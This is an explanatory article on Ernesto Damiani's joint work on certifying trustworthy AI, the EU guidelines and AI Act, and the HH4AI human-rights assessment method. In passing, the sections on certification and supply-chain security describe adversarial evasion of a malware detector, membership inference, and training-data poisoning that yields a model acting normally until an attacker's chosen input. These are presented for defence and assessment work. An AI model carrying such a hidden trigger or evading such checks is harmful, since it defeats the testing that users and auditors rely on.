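# Ernesto Damiani on trustworthy AI, explainability and accountability

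## Who Ernesto Damiani is and what trustworthy AI means in Europe

Ernesto Damiani is a professor of computer science at the University of Milan. He works on software security and on assurance, which means any way of justifying confidence that a system has a stated property. Since at least 2020, he has applied this background to artificial intelligence by co-authoring papers on certifying AI systems, serving in a working group at ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), and taking part in a Milan project on AI and human rights.

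"Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's name for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), a panel appointed by the European Commission, set out its requirements in 2019 guidelines. Five years later, the EU's AI Act turned part of this programme into law. Neither text fully settles how anyone outside a company can know that its system meets the requirements. Damiani's work on AI mainly concerns this gap, and whether a company should have to show compliance with evidence or may simply declare it.

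### Posts, past and present

Damiani's longest-running post is his Milan chair, which he still holds. Stackforce's *Ernesto Damiani*, a machine-compiled career profile and so a weak source, dates the full professorship from February 1996 and lists it as ongoing in spring 2026. Since July 2023 he has also directed a Milan doctoral course in "intersectoral innovation", whose projects often involve companies and public institutions.

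Damiani leads the SESAR research lab at Milan. 5G Italy's *Ernesto Damiani* lists among Damiani's interests the security of service-oriented architectures, which are programs assembled from components that other organisations may run. Someone who depends on such a component usually cannot look inside it and needs another reason to trust it. A hospital or bank that buys an AI model from a supplier is in much the same position, which probably helps explain why a specialist in service security came to write about trustworthy AI. Damiani's publications are mostly technical, and an older version of the biography on SESAR Lab's site, with figures from January 2021, counts 137 journal papers, 336 refereed conference papers and 57 books and chapters.

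From April 2015 Damiani also worked at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, on extended leave from Milan, first in information security. According to Stackforce, Damiani then directed the university's centre for cyber-physical systems (systems in which software controls physical equipment) from June 2018 to December 2024, and was acting dean of computing and mathematical sciences from November 2023 to July 2025. World Policy Conference's undated biography, *Ernesto Damiani*, still lists Damiani as dean. SESAR Lab's newer biography, also titled *Ernesto Damiani*, omits the Khalifa posts, which is consistent with Stackforce's end dates.

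Damiani is also no longer president of CINI, the consortium of Italian university computer science departments. CINI brings together 54 public universities under the supervision of the research ministry, and much of its work goes through 11 national laboratories, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity. Damiani's Stackforce profile dates his presidency from May 2019 to June 2025. The CINI assembly elected Stefano Russo as the new president on 11 September 2025, according to University of Naples Federico II's *Professor Stefano Russo is the new president of the National Interuniversity Consortium*. SESAR Lab and WomenTech's *Ernesto Damiani* both still call Damiani "President of CINI". Leading a national academic body lent some weight to his public statements between 2019 and 2025, but it did not make them CINI's agreed position.

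Damiani's two roles closest to the subject are harder to confirm as current. SESAR Lab describes Damiani as rapporteur of ENISA's ad hoc working group on AI cybersecurity, which produced a report dated 2020. *Ernesto Damiani*, a biography from the University of Milan initiative Human Hall, says Damiani oversees HH4AI, the project that produced a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights. Both biographies use the present tense, but they also include the CINI presidency, which has expired, so they are good evidence that Damiani held these roles but not that either continues in 2026.

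One current tie is commercial. Stackforce lists Damiani as a co-founder, since November 2017, of a company called Moon Cloud.

### How far the record gives Damiani's own view

Very little of the relevant material has Damiani as its only author, and this limits what anyone can attribute to Damiani alone.

The joint technical papers are the firmest evidence of Damiani's views. Everyone who signs a paper commits to its definitions and results, so it is fair to say that Damiani and his co-authors hold, for instance, that a certificate for an AI system should rest on tests of its behaviour. Readers cannot tell from the signatures who first had the idea or who insisted on a particular qualification. An idea that recurs over several years and with changing co-authors is better evidence of Damiani's own conviction than one that appears once.

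The ENISA report is much weaker evidence of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges* (Baylon, Berghoff and colleagues, 2020) is the agency's own survey of threats to AI systems, made with the working group's support. Its 15 named authors are in alphabetical order, so Damiani's place as sixth does not indicate how much Damiani wrote. A rapporteur normally drafts more than an ordinary member, which is a reason to think Damiani contributed to the whole report, but it is not enough to attribute any particular sentence to Damiani.

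HH4AI's method is also the work of a team, and it is more a procedure than an argument. It sets out what its designers think an assessor should ask before an organisation starts using a system. It does not necessarily reflect what each designer thinks of the law that requires the assessment.

A 2024 panel on AI comes closer to Damiani speaking alone, but it survives only as a summary in Italian by someone else. Such a summary may correctly report which side a speaker took but leave out the speaker's conditions, and its wording can't safely be quoted as the speaker's own. The best evidence would be signed essays, recorded keynotes and interviews printed as question and answer. Notices of talks can't replace these, since a listing such as WomenTech's, which names Damiani as a speaker at an event on AI and Italian competitiveness, establishes that he appeared but not what he said.

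### The expert group's guidelines

Damiani's biographies repeatedly mention the ENISA working group, but none mentions a seat on the HLEG. This is some reason to think that Damiani's work responds to the guidelines and that Damiani did not help write them. The HLEG's membership did change, though. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that the Commission had replaced departing members from a reserve list, and that the final group had 50 experts: 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public authorities.

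The group put out a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. As European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises it, trustworthy AI has three components. It should be lawful, respecting all applicable laws and regulations. It should be ethical, respecting ethical principles and values. And it should be robust, in the technical sense and also with regard to the social environment in which people use it. Seven requirements then spell out what this asks of a system and of the people responsible for it:

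- Human agency and oversight: the system should help people to make informed decisions, and people should be able to supervise it, whether by taking part in individual decisions, by monitoring its operation or by keeping overall command.
- Technical robustness and safety: it should be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: besides protecting personal data, the organisation should look after the quality and integrity of its data and control who has access to it.
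- Transparency: there should be a traceable record of the data and the system, explanations should suit the person who receives them, and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to people with disabilities, and its developers should involve those it affects.
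- Societal and environmental well-being: it should benefit people, future generations included, and its developers should consider its effects on society, the environment and other living beings.
- Accountability: someone should answer for the system and its outcomes, auditors should be able to assess it, and people should have an accessible way to seek redress.

The seven requirements call for different kinds of evidence. An engineer can measure accuracy or reproducibility by running the system many times. Such runs can also reveal some forms of bias, once somebody has decided which differences between groups count as unfair. Establishing that a rejected loan applicant has somewhere to complain, or that a named manager answers for the rejection, requires examining the organisation rather than running the system. Testing a system's behaviour, the approach in the certification papers that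 Damiani co-wrote, therefore suits some of the requirements far better than others.

Auditability, which falls under accountability, is the closest the guidelines come to an outside check. It requires that the algorithms, data and design processes can be assessed, but does not oblige anyone to assess them.

The group built a self-assessment tool for applying the requirements. The guidelines included a first assessment list, which organisations tried out between 26 June and 1 December 2019. They commented on it through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The group presented the revised list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. It exists as a document and as a prototype web tool, and can be used by both developers and deployers, the organisations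 that put a system to use.

ALTAI is also flexible by design. *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, published by DataEthics.eu, whose co-founder sat on the HLEG, explains that users can choose the elements relevant to their system. This makes sense for a tool meant to get a development team thinking, since a music recommender and a diagnostic tool raise different problems. But it makes ALTAI much less useful to outsiders, because the organisation that built the system also selects the questions, answers them and judges the answers. If the company then announces that its product has "passed", customers have little more than its word to rely on.

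In a commentary that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, one member of the group called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The member considered the guidelines a compromise and was not proud of them, but still rated them the best text in the world on the subject. One could answer that "trustworthy" here just means that people have good reason to rely on a system, which is all that engineers who test for trustworthiness need it to mean. That answer seems adequate for machines, but it doesn't address the worry about companies, because a firm can have one version of a product tested honestly and still mislead the public about how it uses the product.

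### From guidelines to the AI Act

Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It draws fairly directly on the HLEG's seven requirements, which the European Commission described as guiding the legislation it was then preparing.

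The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most uses with few or no new duties. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

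The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, govern the data behind it, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers adequate instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make sure it is suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Most of these requirements have counterparts in the guidelines. The main omission is environmental well-being, which the Act leaves largely to voluntary codes for high-risk systems. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. This sometimes involves an outside body, but the provider's own checks are often enough. Some deployers must also assess how the system may affect people's fundamental rights.

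These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendment moves most of the high-risk obligations to fixed later dates. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

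The National Law Review warns companies against treating this as a general pause, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date has not changed, except for provisions with their own dates. The amendment does simplify documentation duties, on which any outside check would depend, for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's high-risk requirements for recruitment and credit-scoring software do not bind firms until December 2027, so a firm that advertises its software as meeting them before then is referring to duties it does not yet have.

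## Trustworthiness as behaviour shown by tests

Damiani's joint papers on trustworthy AI are mostly about certification, in which a trusted authority attests that a system has a stated property, based on collected evidence. These properties, such as fairness, robustness or privacy, are non-functional, meaning they describe how a system behaves rather than what task it performs.

### Certifying a model from outside

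In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and an inspector can read them. In *Certified Machine-Learning Models*, Damiani and Ardagna (2020) call code inspection "pointless" for machine learning, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on the data and parameters used to train it. Two lenders could run identical code and still treat applicants very differently if one had trained its model on biased records of past loans.

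Damiani and Claudio Ardagna, a Milan colleague, proposed checking a model while it is in use, whereas other researchers were trying to prevent bad behaviour by controlling training sets and parameters in advance. In their framework, the certifier first defines a property with a test suite. A suite for fairness might consist of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and a fair model would score both applications in a pair alike. Statistical monitoring then checks whether the model keeps to this behaviour on real requests, which may be quite different from those in the laboratory. Finally, the certifier combines the monitors' results into a certificate for the whole application, which may contain several models. The certificate is dynamic because it depends on continuing results from the monitors.

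None of this requires access to the training data. Damiani and Ardagna wanted certification to work in heavily regulated fields such as transport, energy and healthcare, even when the authority is "not privy to the model training". That is an advantage if the supplier treats its data as a trade secret. However, a monitor can only check the inputs that arrive. If a model fails on one rare kind of patient, the monitor can detect the failure only when such patients turn up, and perhaps only after several have.

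### The three-factor scheme

Anisetti, Ardagna, Damiani and a fourth author (2023) developed the idea into a fuller scheme in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*. They write that certification needs to cover "the behavior of the application driven by ML models", not a theoretical notion about the models themselves. On this view, an application is fair if it does not discriminate among its users and robust if it keeps working reliably under attack.

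They start from the certification model that assessors already use for ordinary software, a triple ⟨p, ToC, E⟩, where p is the property, ToC is the target of certification (the application), and E is the evidence collection model, for instance a set of test cases. A certification authority writes the triple, an accredited laboratory carries out E on the target, and the authority awards a certificate if the evidence supports p. Unlike with ALTAI, the company that built the system neither chooses the tests nor marks them.

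Machine learning complicates each part of the triple. Certifiers used to describe the target as a list of components with clear, deterministic behaviour, and a learned model does not fit that description. They could also define a property such as confidentiality without saying how to check it. But there is no agreed definition of a model's robustness, so Anisetti and colleagues include in the definition how to verify the property, including how to craft the attacks. Other properties, including explainability, need the same treatment.

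The third difficulty is that testing an application through its interfaces may reveal too little about a model, so the laboratory must also gather evidence from the training data and the training process. The authors compare examining training data to evaluating a programmer's skills and experience, which traditional certification does not do. The fourth is that a component of the application may itself be a pipeline of further models, so a certifier has to build the certificate for the whole from certificates for the parts. The authors leave this mostly to future work, so composing certificates, one of the three ideas from 2020, was still partly unsolved three years later.

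For the other challenges they split the certification model into three independent ones, each with its own property, target and evidence:

- The data factor covers the dataset that developers used for training and validation, such as whether it is balanced and whether anyone has tampered with it.
- The process factor covers how the developers trained the model, which the laboratory can check from the code and from checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved along the way.
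- The model factor covers how the finished model behaves in operation.

The overall property is the union of the three factors, although a factor may not matter for some properties. This loses part of the 2020 design's appeal, because two of the three factors require access to the training, so an authority that has to stay outside can complete only one.

### A malware detector that fails

Anisetti and colleagues try the scheme on a program that uses a deep learning model to detect malware from a computer's performance metrics. The model was trained partly on field data and partly on synthetic data. The property they test for is robustness against inference-time attacks, in which an adversary perturbs the metrics so that running malware looks harmless.

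For the data factor, robustness means that the training set contains no poisoned samples, which attackers plant to shift the model's learned boundary between malware and benign software. The assessors run a detection technique over the training set, find no such samples and record a pass. The process factor requires two hardening techniques. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it is learning, and randomized smoothing adds random noise to the inputs to make the model's answers less sensitive to small changes in them. The assessors inspect the training process and find neither technique, so this factor fails.

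For the model factor, the assessors craft adversarial malware samples and send them to the detector. To pass, the detector must achieve a recall (the share of these samples it catches) above 0.95. Its recall is 0 because it classifies every disguised sample as benign software.

This case shows why testing is useful. A developer who had carefully cleaned the training data could have truthfully said so on a self-assessment form, and a customer reading it would not have learned that the detector failed completely under attack.

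The rules for awarding certificates are less reassuring, because the authority may either merge the three results under rules fixed in advance or award a certificate for each factor separately. With separate awards, this detector could hold a robustness certificate for the data factor while missing every attack in the test. A vendor would probably not advertise the other two results. The authors don't say which merging rules an authority should adopt, and a bad choice could defeat the purpose of the tests.

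They anticipate the objection that only the model factor matters. They reply that the three factors together let users understand how the data, the training and the finished model each contribute, and that the failure in the process explains the failure in the model. This is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the detector with both techniques and attacking it again, which the example does not do.

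The process factor is therefore useful as a diagnosis, but it is harder to defend as a condition for a certificate because it depends on the use of named techniques rather than on results. Developers fail if they harden a model by some newer method, and pass even if they apply adversarial training badly. The model factor should detect badly applied training, but only if the laboratory tries the right attacks.

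### What a pass leaves open

Passing a test against one attack does not show robustness to others. Anisetti and colleagues discuss attacks that work out from a model's predictions whether a particular record was in its training data. They write that if the application returns only the predicted label, the attack fails and privacy is preserved, even though nobody has installed a specific protection. Judging behaviour is appealing because it checks whether information leaks, whichever defence the developer chose. But the conclusion holds only for attacks that need more than the label. An attacker who can work from labels alone could still learn whether someone's record was in the training data, even if the application had been certified.

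The scheme partly addresses this problem, since the definition of the property includes how to carry out the attack, and a careful reader of the certificate can see what the laboratory tried. The authors also accept that their tests need support from other methods. They mention abstract interpretation, a mathematical technique that can sometimes prove that no input within a given range will change a model's answer, and the inspection of a simpler, transparent model that stands in for the original. A proof covers all the attacks within its range, which no finite set of tests can do, but it does not cover attacks outside that range.

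The other problem is that once the developer retrains the model, the certificate describes a system that is no longer in use. Anisetti and colleagues reply that certification must follow a model through its changes and should even steer them, so that the model keeps the certified property. Interviews with experts in industry and academia suggest that this is hard. TUM's *New Article on AI Assessment Accepted for Publication in IEEE Access* summarises the resulting 2025 paper by Kathrin Brecker and five co-authors, including Ardagna and Anisetti but not Damiani. They conclude that current assessment methods, including certification, deserve only limited trust because AI systems keep changing. Bena, in *New Paper Accepted*, describes the paper as one of the first attempts to find out what practitioners think about AI assessment. Several of Damiani's regular co-authors put their names to this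 sceptical finding, and Damiani himself had voiced doubts about certification in 2024.

### Keeping a property stable

In *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna, Damiani and colleagues propose that an operator keep a pool of trained models and switch between them when the one in use starts to lose a property. Bena lists the paper as accepted in October 2024.

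The test case is software that estimates bail, and the property tested is fairness. For each real case, the system generates copies that cover every combination of gender and race, uses a model to estimate bail for all of them, and computes the variance of the estimates. A low variance means gender and race make little difference to the amount.

The authors use a multi-armed bandit to choose which model to test on each case. The method is named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each model has a Beta probability distribution whose parameters, α and β, in effect count its passes and failures. When a case arrives, the system draws a random value from each model's distribution and tests the model with the highest draw. If the variance is below a set threshold, α goes up by 1; otherwise, β does. Models that do well are therefore tested more often,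 while the rest are still tested occasionally.

The system stops and decides once the likely gain from choosing a different model is below a small margin, commonly 1%, in at least 95% of its simulations. It then ranks the models by α/(α + β) and uses the top one for the next round, or "window". A setting called memory determines how much of the old count carries over. With a memory of 10%, a model that ended one window with α = 110 and β = 2 starts the next with α = 11 and β = 1, since neither number may fall below 1. If the model in use falls too far behind the best available model during a window, an emergency rule replaces it early with the second-ranked model.

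The authors tested this on records of people in Connecticut awaiting trial in detention, with more than four million data points. They trained five models of the same simple type, Naive Bayes, and ran ten experiments, dropping one model that never came first in the initial comparison. More memory made the system steadier, with the average number of model changes falling from 34 with a memory of 5% to 20 with 10% and 16 with 25%. But the residual error, which measures how far the choices depart from those of a version without memory, was 48.85% higher with a memory of 25% than with 5%. Of the early replacements made under the emergency rule, 89% proved justified by the end of the window, and in 93% of those cases the replacement finished first.

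However, these figures measure agreement with the system's own later ranking, not how fairly it would treat defendants. The emergency rule also compares the model in use only with others in the pool, so it would be unlikely to trigger if all the models became less fair together. The fairness test varies only gender and race, so a model could pass it and still rely on a record of past offences that reflects unequal policing.

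Anisetti and colleagues say that their method "guarantees" stable behaviour. That seems too strong for a trial of one property on one dataset, to which they added no artificial deterioration. The method also doesn't produce a certificate, since the operator runs it without an outside authority. An authority could perhaps certify the whole pool and the rule for switching. That would be more work than certifying one model, but the certificate should stay valid for longer.

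### Securing data, models and suppliers

Tests of behaviour are weakest against sabotage, because an attacker who poisons the training data can produce a model that behaves normally until it receives an input the attacker has chosen. This is a good reason to keep the data and process factors, despite their faults. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) argues more broadly that people can use AI in a trustworthy manner only when it is secure. Two ENISA staff members edited the report, with "feedback, insight and validation" from Damiani's working group.

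ENISA sorts what needs protecting into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and their environment, and artefacts. It then describes 74 threats and the assets that each affects. These threats bear on trust because they can undermine the standard aims of computer security, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, if an attacker compromises a system's integrity, accountability suffers because it becomes harder to establish who was responsible for an action. Explanations of the system's outputs also become less reliable. Several of the expert group's seven requirements therefore depend on security, but security alone is not enough, since a perfectly secure system can still discriminate. ENISA leaves ethics to the expert group.

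Suppliers matter to security because few organisations build everything themselves. A company may buy data from a broker, start from someone else's trained model and run the result on a third company's cloud, and an attack on any of these suppliers can reach its customers. ENISA therefore calls the security of the AI supply chain "of paramount importance". It also suggests that certification could spare managers the difficult choice between accepting security risks and paying to reduce them.

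### Catalogues and language models

The Milan group's later work includes *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, written without Damiani. It offers a catalogue of 21 checks that cover five properties across data collection, training and evaluation. An assessor fixes the scope, selects the checks, gathers the evidence and then decides whether the system complies. Anisetti and colleagues warn that claiming trustworthiness without evidence may damage users' trust.

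Their example, a system that outlines tumours in MRI scans, still shows a preference for procedure over results. One check sensibly requires training data from at least three scanner makers. Another requires the developers to compare the model with one trained on centralised data, and is passed if they did so, however badly the model performed.

In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026), Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, including Damiani, find that the usual assumptions of certification don't hold for large language models. Suppliers often disclose little about a model's training, and even with full access the training data are too extensive to check. Existing assessments concentrate on accuracy and look mainly at outputs. "Robustness" may mean tolerance of typing errors, resistance to manipulation, or the soundness of the code that a model writes. Using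 one language model to assess another doesn't solve the problem, because the model doing the assessing needs to be assessed too.

The new scheme collects evidence on four dimensions: pre-training, adaptation to a particular task, inference (the model's responses in use) and the artifact produced, such as a piece of code. It also no longer requires a single correct result. A language model that drives a car might brake for a pedestrian or swerve, and both could be acceptable. The authority therefore draws up a graph of compatible behaviours, with the checks for each, and the laboratory follows the branch that the system takes. In the main example, an application writes configuration files for an online service, and the laboratory requests a file that will keep the service available under load. If the file sets up several copies of the service without balancing the load, the laboratory checks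 that traffic can be routed between them. If it includes an automatic load balancer, the laboratory checks the limits on the number of copies.

Damiani, Anisetti and Ardagna all list Moon Cloud, which Damiani co-founded, as an affiliation on this paper. The application in the paper's experiments assesses the security of cloud systems. The authors therefore have some commercial interest in the field, which is a reason to want trials by other groups.

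One part of the scheme is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 claim that certifiers should judge behaviour. In their configuration example, Bena and colleagues allow two routes to a certificate of robustness. The first relies on evidence about adaptation, inference and the artifact, and would suit a model whose supplier keeps its pre-training secret. The second relies on evidence about pre-training and adaptation alone, so an application could earn the certificate without anyone testing what it produces. An authority that accepts the 2023 claim should leave out the second route.

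## Explainability and human oversight

In the certification papers, a model's certificate is based on its behaviour, so a bank could hold one for its lending model and still be unable to explain the model's decision to a rejected applicant. Explainability, the extent to which people can get understandable reasons for a system's output, has two roles in Damiani's joint work.

In the certification papers, explainability is a property that an authority might certify, alongside fairness, robustness and privacy. Anisetti and colleagues complained in 2023 that it still had no commonly accepted, rigorous definition. They called the certification of machine learning "more an art than a science", with ad hoc solutions for each property. They didn't define explainability or make it a condition of the other certificates. In 2020, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, including Damiani, had argued that treating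 models as black boxes makes automated decisions unpredictable. They responded by verifying properties such as fairness and privacy.

In *HH4AI* (2025), Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues start from human rights instead. They write that transparency requires users to understand an AI system's processes, data sources and "decision-making logic". On this view, people have a claim to an explanation however well the system does in tests. But the word "users" can exclude people affected by the system's decisions. The user of a lending model is the bank's loan officer, while the person who most needs the reasons is the applicant, who may never see the system.

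Damiani's own position on explainability has to be inferred from these joint papers, because the known subjects of his talks and interviews are only related topics. SESAR Lab's *Italian Healthcare World* (2021) announces a video interview about AI in health care, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Damiani (2023) gave opening remarks at a World Policy Conference workshop, which the chair introduced as dealing with trust and governance. The programme of Università degli Studi di Milano's *Knowledge for Human Rights* (2025) lists a talk by Damiani on strengthening the "professional ethics" of language models through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The title alone is weak evidence, but it suggests more interest in steering what a model produces than in explaining it.

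### What a refused applicant can learn

Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application, and the bank holds a fairness certificate of the kind Damiani and Ardagna proposed. The certificate gives her some reason to believe that a man with the same application would also have been rejected, because the certifier tested pairs of applications that differed only in sex. This is useful, and she couldn't have found it out alone, but it concerns how the model treats applicants in general. She still doesn't know what counted against her, or whether somebody typed her income wrongly.

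An explanation addresses an applicant's own case. Ceravolo and colleagues mention two common tools, SHAP and LIME, when describing the Alan Turing Institute's guidance. SHAP divides the gap between the model's average score and the applicant's score among the items in her application. If the average is 0.60, the pass mark 0.50 and her score 0.35, SHAP might attribute −0.25 to her existing debts, −0.05 to a short time in her job and +0.05 to her income, which add up to the whole gap. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application, records how the model scores them, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model is meant to be accurate only for applications close to hers.

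With reasons like these she can challenge a wrong figure or pay off some debt before applying again. Tramacere, Di Vece and colleagues (2025) say the purpose of explainable AI is to put a person in control of the "why", the "why not" and what could have been changed. However, an explanation of one decision doesn't show whether the model treats men and women alike. The bank could accurately tell every applicant how their debts affected the decision, even if the model weighed the same debts more heavily for women. The explanation may also be inaccurate, because LIME's simple model can fit most of the altered copies and still be wrong about her case.

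Neither the certificate nor the explanation shows that the bank's pass mark is reasonable, because a model can apply an overly strict pass mark equally to everyone and still produce clear explanations. Neither requires anyone at the bank to look at her application again, so she also needs a person with the authority to change the decision.

An authority could perhaps certify explainability too. A certifier might take 1,000 refused applications, make the change that each explanation says would be enough for acceptance, and resubmit them. If the model accepted at least 95%, the explanations would pass. This would show that the explanations are faithful to the model, but not that applicants understand them. Checking that would require asking applicants. Anisetti and colleagues also note that sensitive training data affects explainability, presumably because a full explanation might expose other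 people's records.

### How the HH4AI method works

HH4AI is a method for conducting the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that the AI Act requires of some deployers. Nine of its thirteen authors are from the University of Milan, including computer scientists and constitutional lawyers. The other four work at Deloitte, which advises companies on compliance and so has a commercial interest in methods its clients might adopt.

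The assessment has three phases and a final output:

1. System overview (Phase 0). The organisation records the system's purpose, its stakeholders, the context of use and the stage of its life cycle. It also records whether the system operates in a sensitive area, such as biometric data, and who must keep the overview up to date.
2. Human rights checklist (Phase 1). The overview determines which questions apply. Each question belongs to a guiding criterion, such as human oversight, which the authors map to fundamental rights, and staff who know the relevant area answer it. A criterion that receives a high relevance score goes on to the next phase.
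3. Impact assessment (Phase 2). For each remaining criterion, the responsible member of staff considers several scenarios in which the system could harm people's rights. That person must supply documents or other evidence that the organisation's existing controls work, and state who maintains them.
4. Final output. The organisation receives charts and tables of the results, with a list of remedial actions. Each action has a type, a description and an owner.

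In Phase 2 the assessor considers how each scenario would affect individuals and society, how much effort it would take to reverse the harm, and how long the harm would last. The assessor then rates the scenario "relevant" if its impact is significant and calls for immediate action, "partially relevant" if its impact is moderate and may need intervention, or "irrelevant" if it has no meaningful impact. Scenarios rated relevant or partially relevant receive a remedial action.

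Ceravolo and colleagues don't explain how to combine the four aspects into one rating, so two assessors could agree on all four and still rate a scenario differently. They also write that a criterion needs no further action if most of its scenarios are irrelevant. If a criterion has five scenarios, four irrelevant and one in which patients come to serious harm, the rule for scenarios requires a remedy, but the rule for criteria requires no further action. An organisation using the method should follow the rule for scenarios, because the four irrelevant scenarios don't make the harm in the fifth less serious.

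A more basic omission is likelihood, since all four aspects concern only how bad the harm would be. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, proposes a rival method, FRIAct, that includes both severity and likelihood. A questionnaire produces a general risk indicator, and a matrix of severity and probability produces a score for each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Combining the two gives the system's overall risk to each right. The paper applies FRIAct to LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that combines a conventional machine-learning model with a generative assistant for the people making decisions.

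Such numbers can make guesses look like measurements, because the organisation still chooses the severity and the probability. But outsiders can later compare the estimated probability with what happens. If a bank predicts that wrongful refusals will be rare and hundreds of applicants then win complaints, the assessment was wrong.

### The triage chatbot

The HH4AI team illustrates the method with a fictional chatbot for hospital triage. The chatbot collects preliminary information from patients and writes structured reports for clinicians, using large language models and retrieval-augmented generation. The assessment covers three criteria, two of which reach Phase 2.

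The assessors see no need to examine data governance beyond the checklist, because the hospital has policies that minimise the use of personal data and keep it traceable, and it verifies external data sources.

The assessment of human oversight and control continues because the hospital has no formal way for staff to review and override the chatbot's recommendations. In Phase 2, the assessors consider a scenario in which staff accept recommendations without structured validation, and rate it relevant. The hospital introduces override protocols and guidelines for monitoring performance, and the rating falls to partially relevant. The final output adds a requirement that medical staff approve each triage recommendation before it becomes final.

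The fairness and non-discrimination criterion also moves to Phase 2, because limited accessibility features could exclude some patients. The Phase 2 scenario, which the assessors rate relevant, is that some demographic groups are underrepresented. The remedies are periodic bias assessments and revised training data. Neither would add accessibility features, so the final list has no specific remedy for the original problem.

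The system overview contains a more serious mistake. It excludes the questions about generative AI because the chatbot supposedly has no generative functions, but the chatbot uses large language models to write its reports. The checklist uses the overview to filter its questions, and no later phase checks whether the overview was right. A hospital that made the same mistake would therefore never reach a question about, for example, the model inventing a symptom.

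This is a toy example, and the authors call its remedies illustrative. But the method's designers misclassified a system they had invented, so a busy hospital could easily do the same with a real one. Someone who didn't write the overview should probably review it before the filter removes any questions. The method does leave a written record, and an auditor who knew what the chatbot was could find the error quickly.

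### Whether oversight works

The AI Act's provisions on human oversight include a procedure for stopping a system safely. Pellizzone, a constitutional lawyer at Milan, sees "healthy realism" in these provisions because they guard against people relying so heavily on a system's results that they lose the ability to question them.

HH4AI calls this danger automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. The questions for the hospital are whether staff have a formal way to review and override recommendations, whether the controls work, and who is responsible for them. Testing the chatbot alone could not answer these questions.

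The remedy is less convincing, because staff already accepted recommendations too readily, and requiring them to approve each one doesn't make them any more likely to disagree. A tired nurse with forty patients waiting can approve forty recommendations in a few minutes, which would give the hospital complete records of human approval but very little oversight.

Before using the chatbot on patients, the hospital could test whether clinicians reject dangerous recommendations. It could give them 200 simulated cases, including 20 with recommendations that a panel of doctors had judged dangerous, and count how many of the 20 they rejected. Rejecting 18 would justify some confidence in the override protocol, but if they rejected only 5, the rating should stay at "relevant", whatever the protocol requires. This trial would apply the approach of the certification papers to the clinicians and the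 chatbot together.

Explanations should help the clinicians, who can hardly judge a recommendation without knowing what it is based on. Tramacere and colleagues consider explainability crucial to preserving people's autonomy when they work with AI. But a fluent explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive, so it would be worth running the trial both with and without explanations.

### HH4AI and the expert group's requirements

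Ceravolo and colleagues name six areas that an assessment may cover: data governance, human oversight and control, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency, accountability, and AI literacy. They present these as examples, so an area that they don't name may still appear in the full checklist. With that caution, the areas compare with the High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements as follows:

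| Expert group's requirement | Treatment in HH4AI |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Keeps oversight as an area; doesn't name helping people to make informed decisions |
| Technical robustness and safety | Drops it as a named area; the authors discuss security and reliability elsewhere |
| Privacy and data governance | Keeps it under data governance, including limits on personal data |
| Transparency | Keeps it |
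| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Keeps fairness and accessibility; leaves the involvement of affected people to future work |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Turns effects on society into one aspect of every scenario; has no named area for the environment |
| Accountability | Keeps it and adds an owner for each remedy; has no step for people seeking redress |

The main addition is AI literacy, which the guidelines don't make a separate requirement, but the loss of robustness and redress matters more. The certification papers test robustness more thoroughly than any other property, and a triage system that fails under attack threatens patients' rights as surely as a biased one. Without a step for redress, the refused applicant might have nowhere to complain, even though under HH4AI the bank would know which employee was responsible for each remedy.

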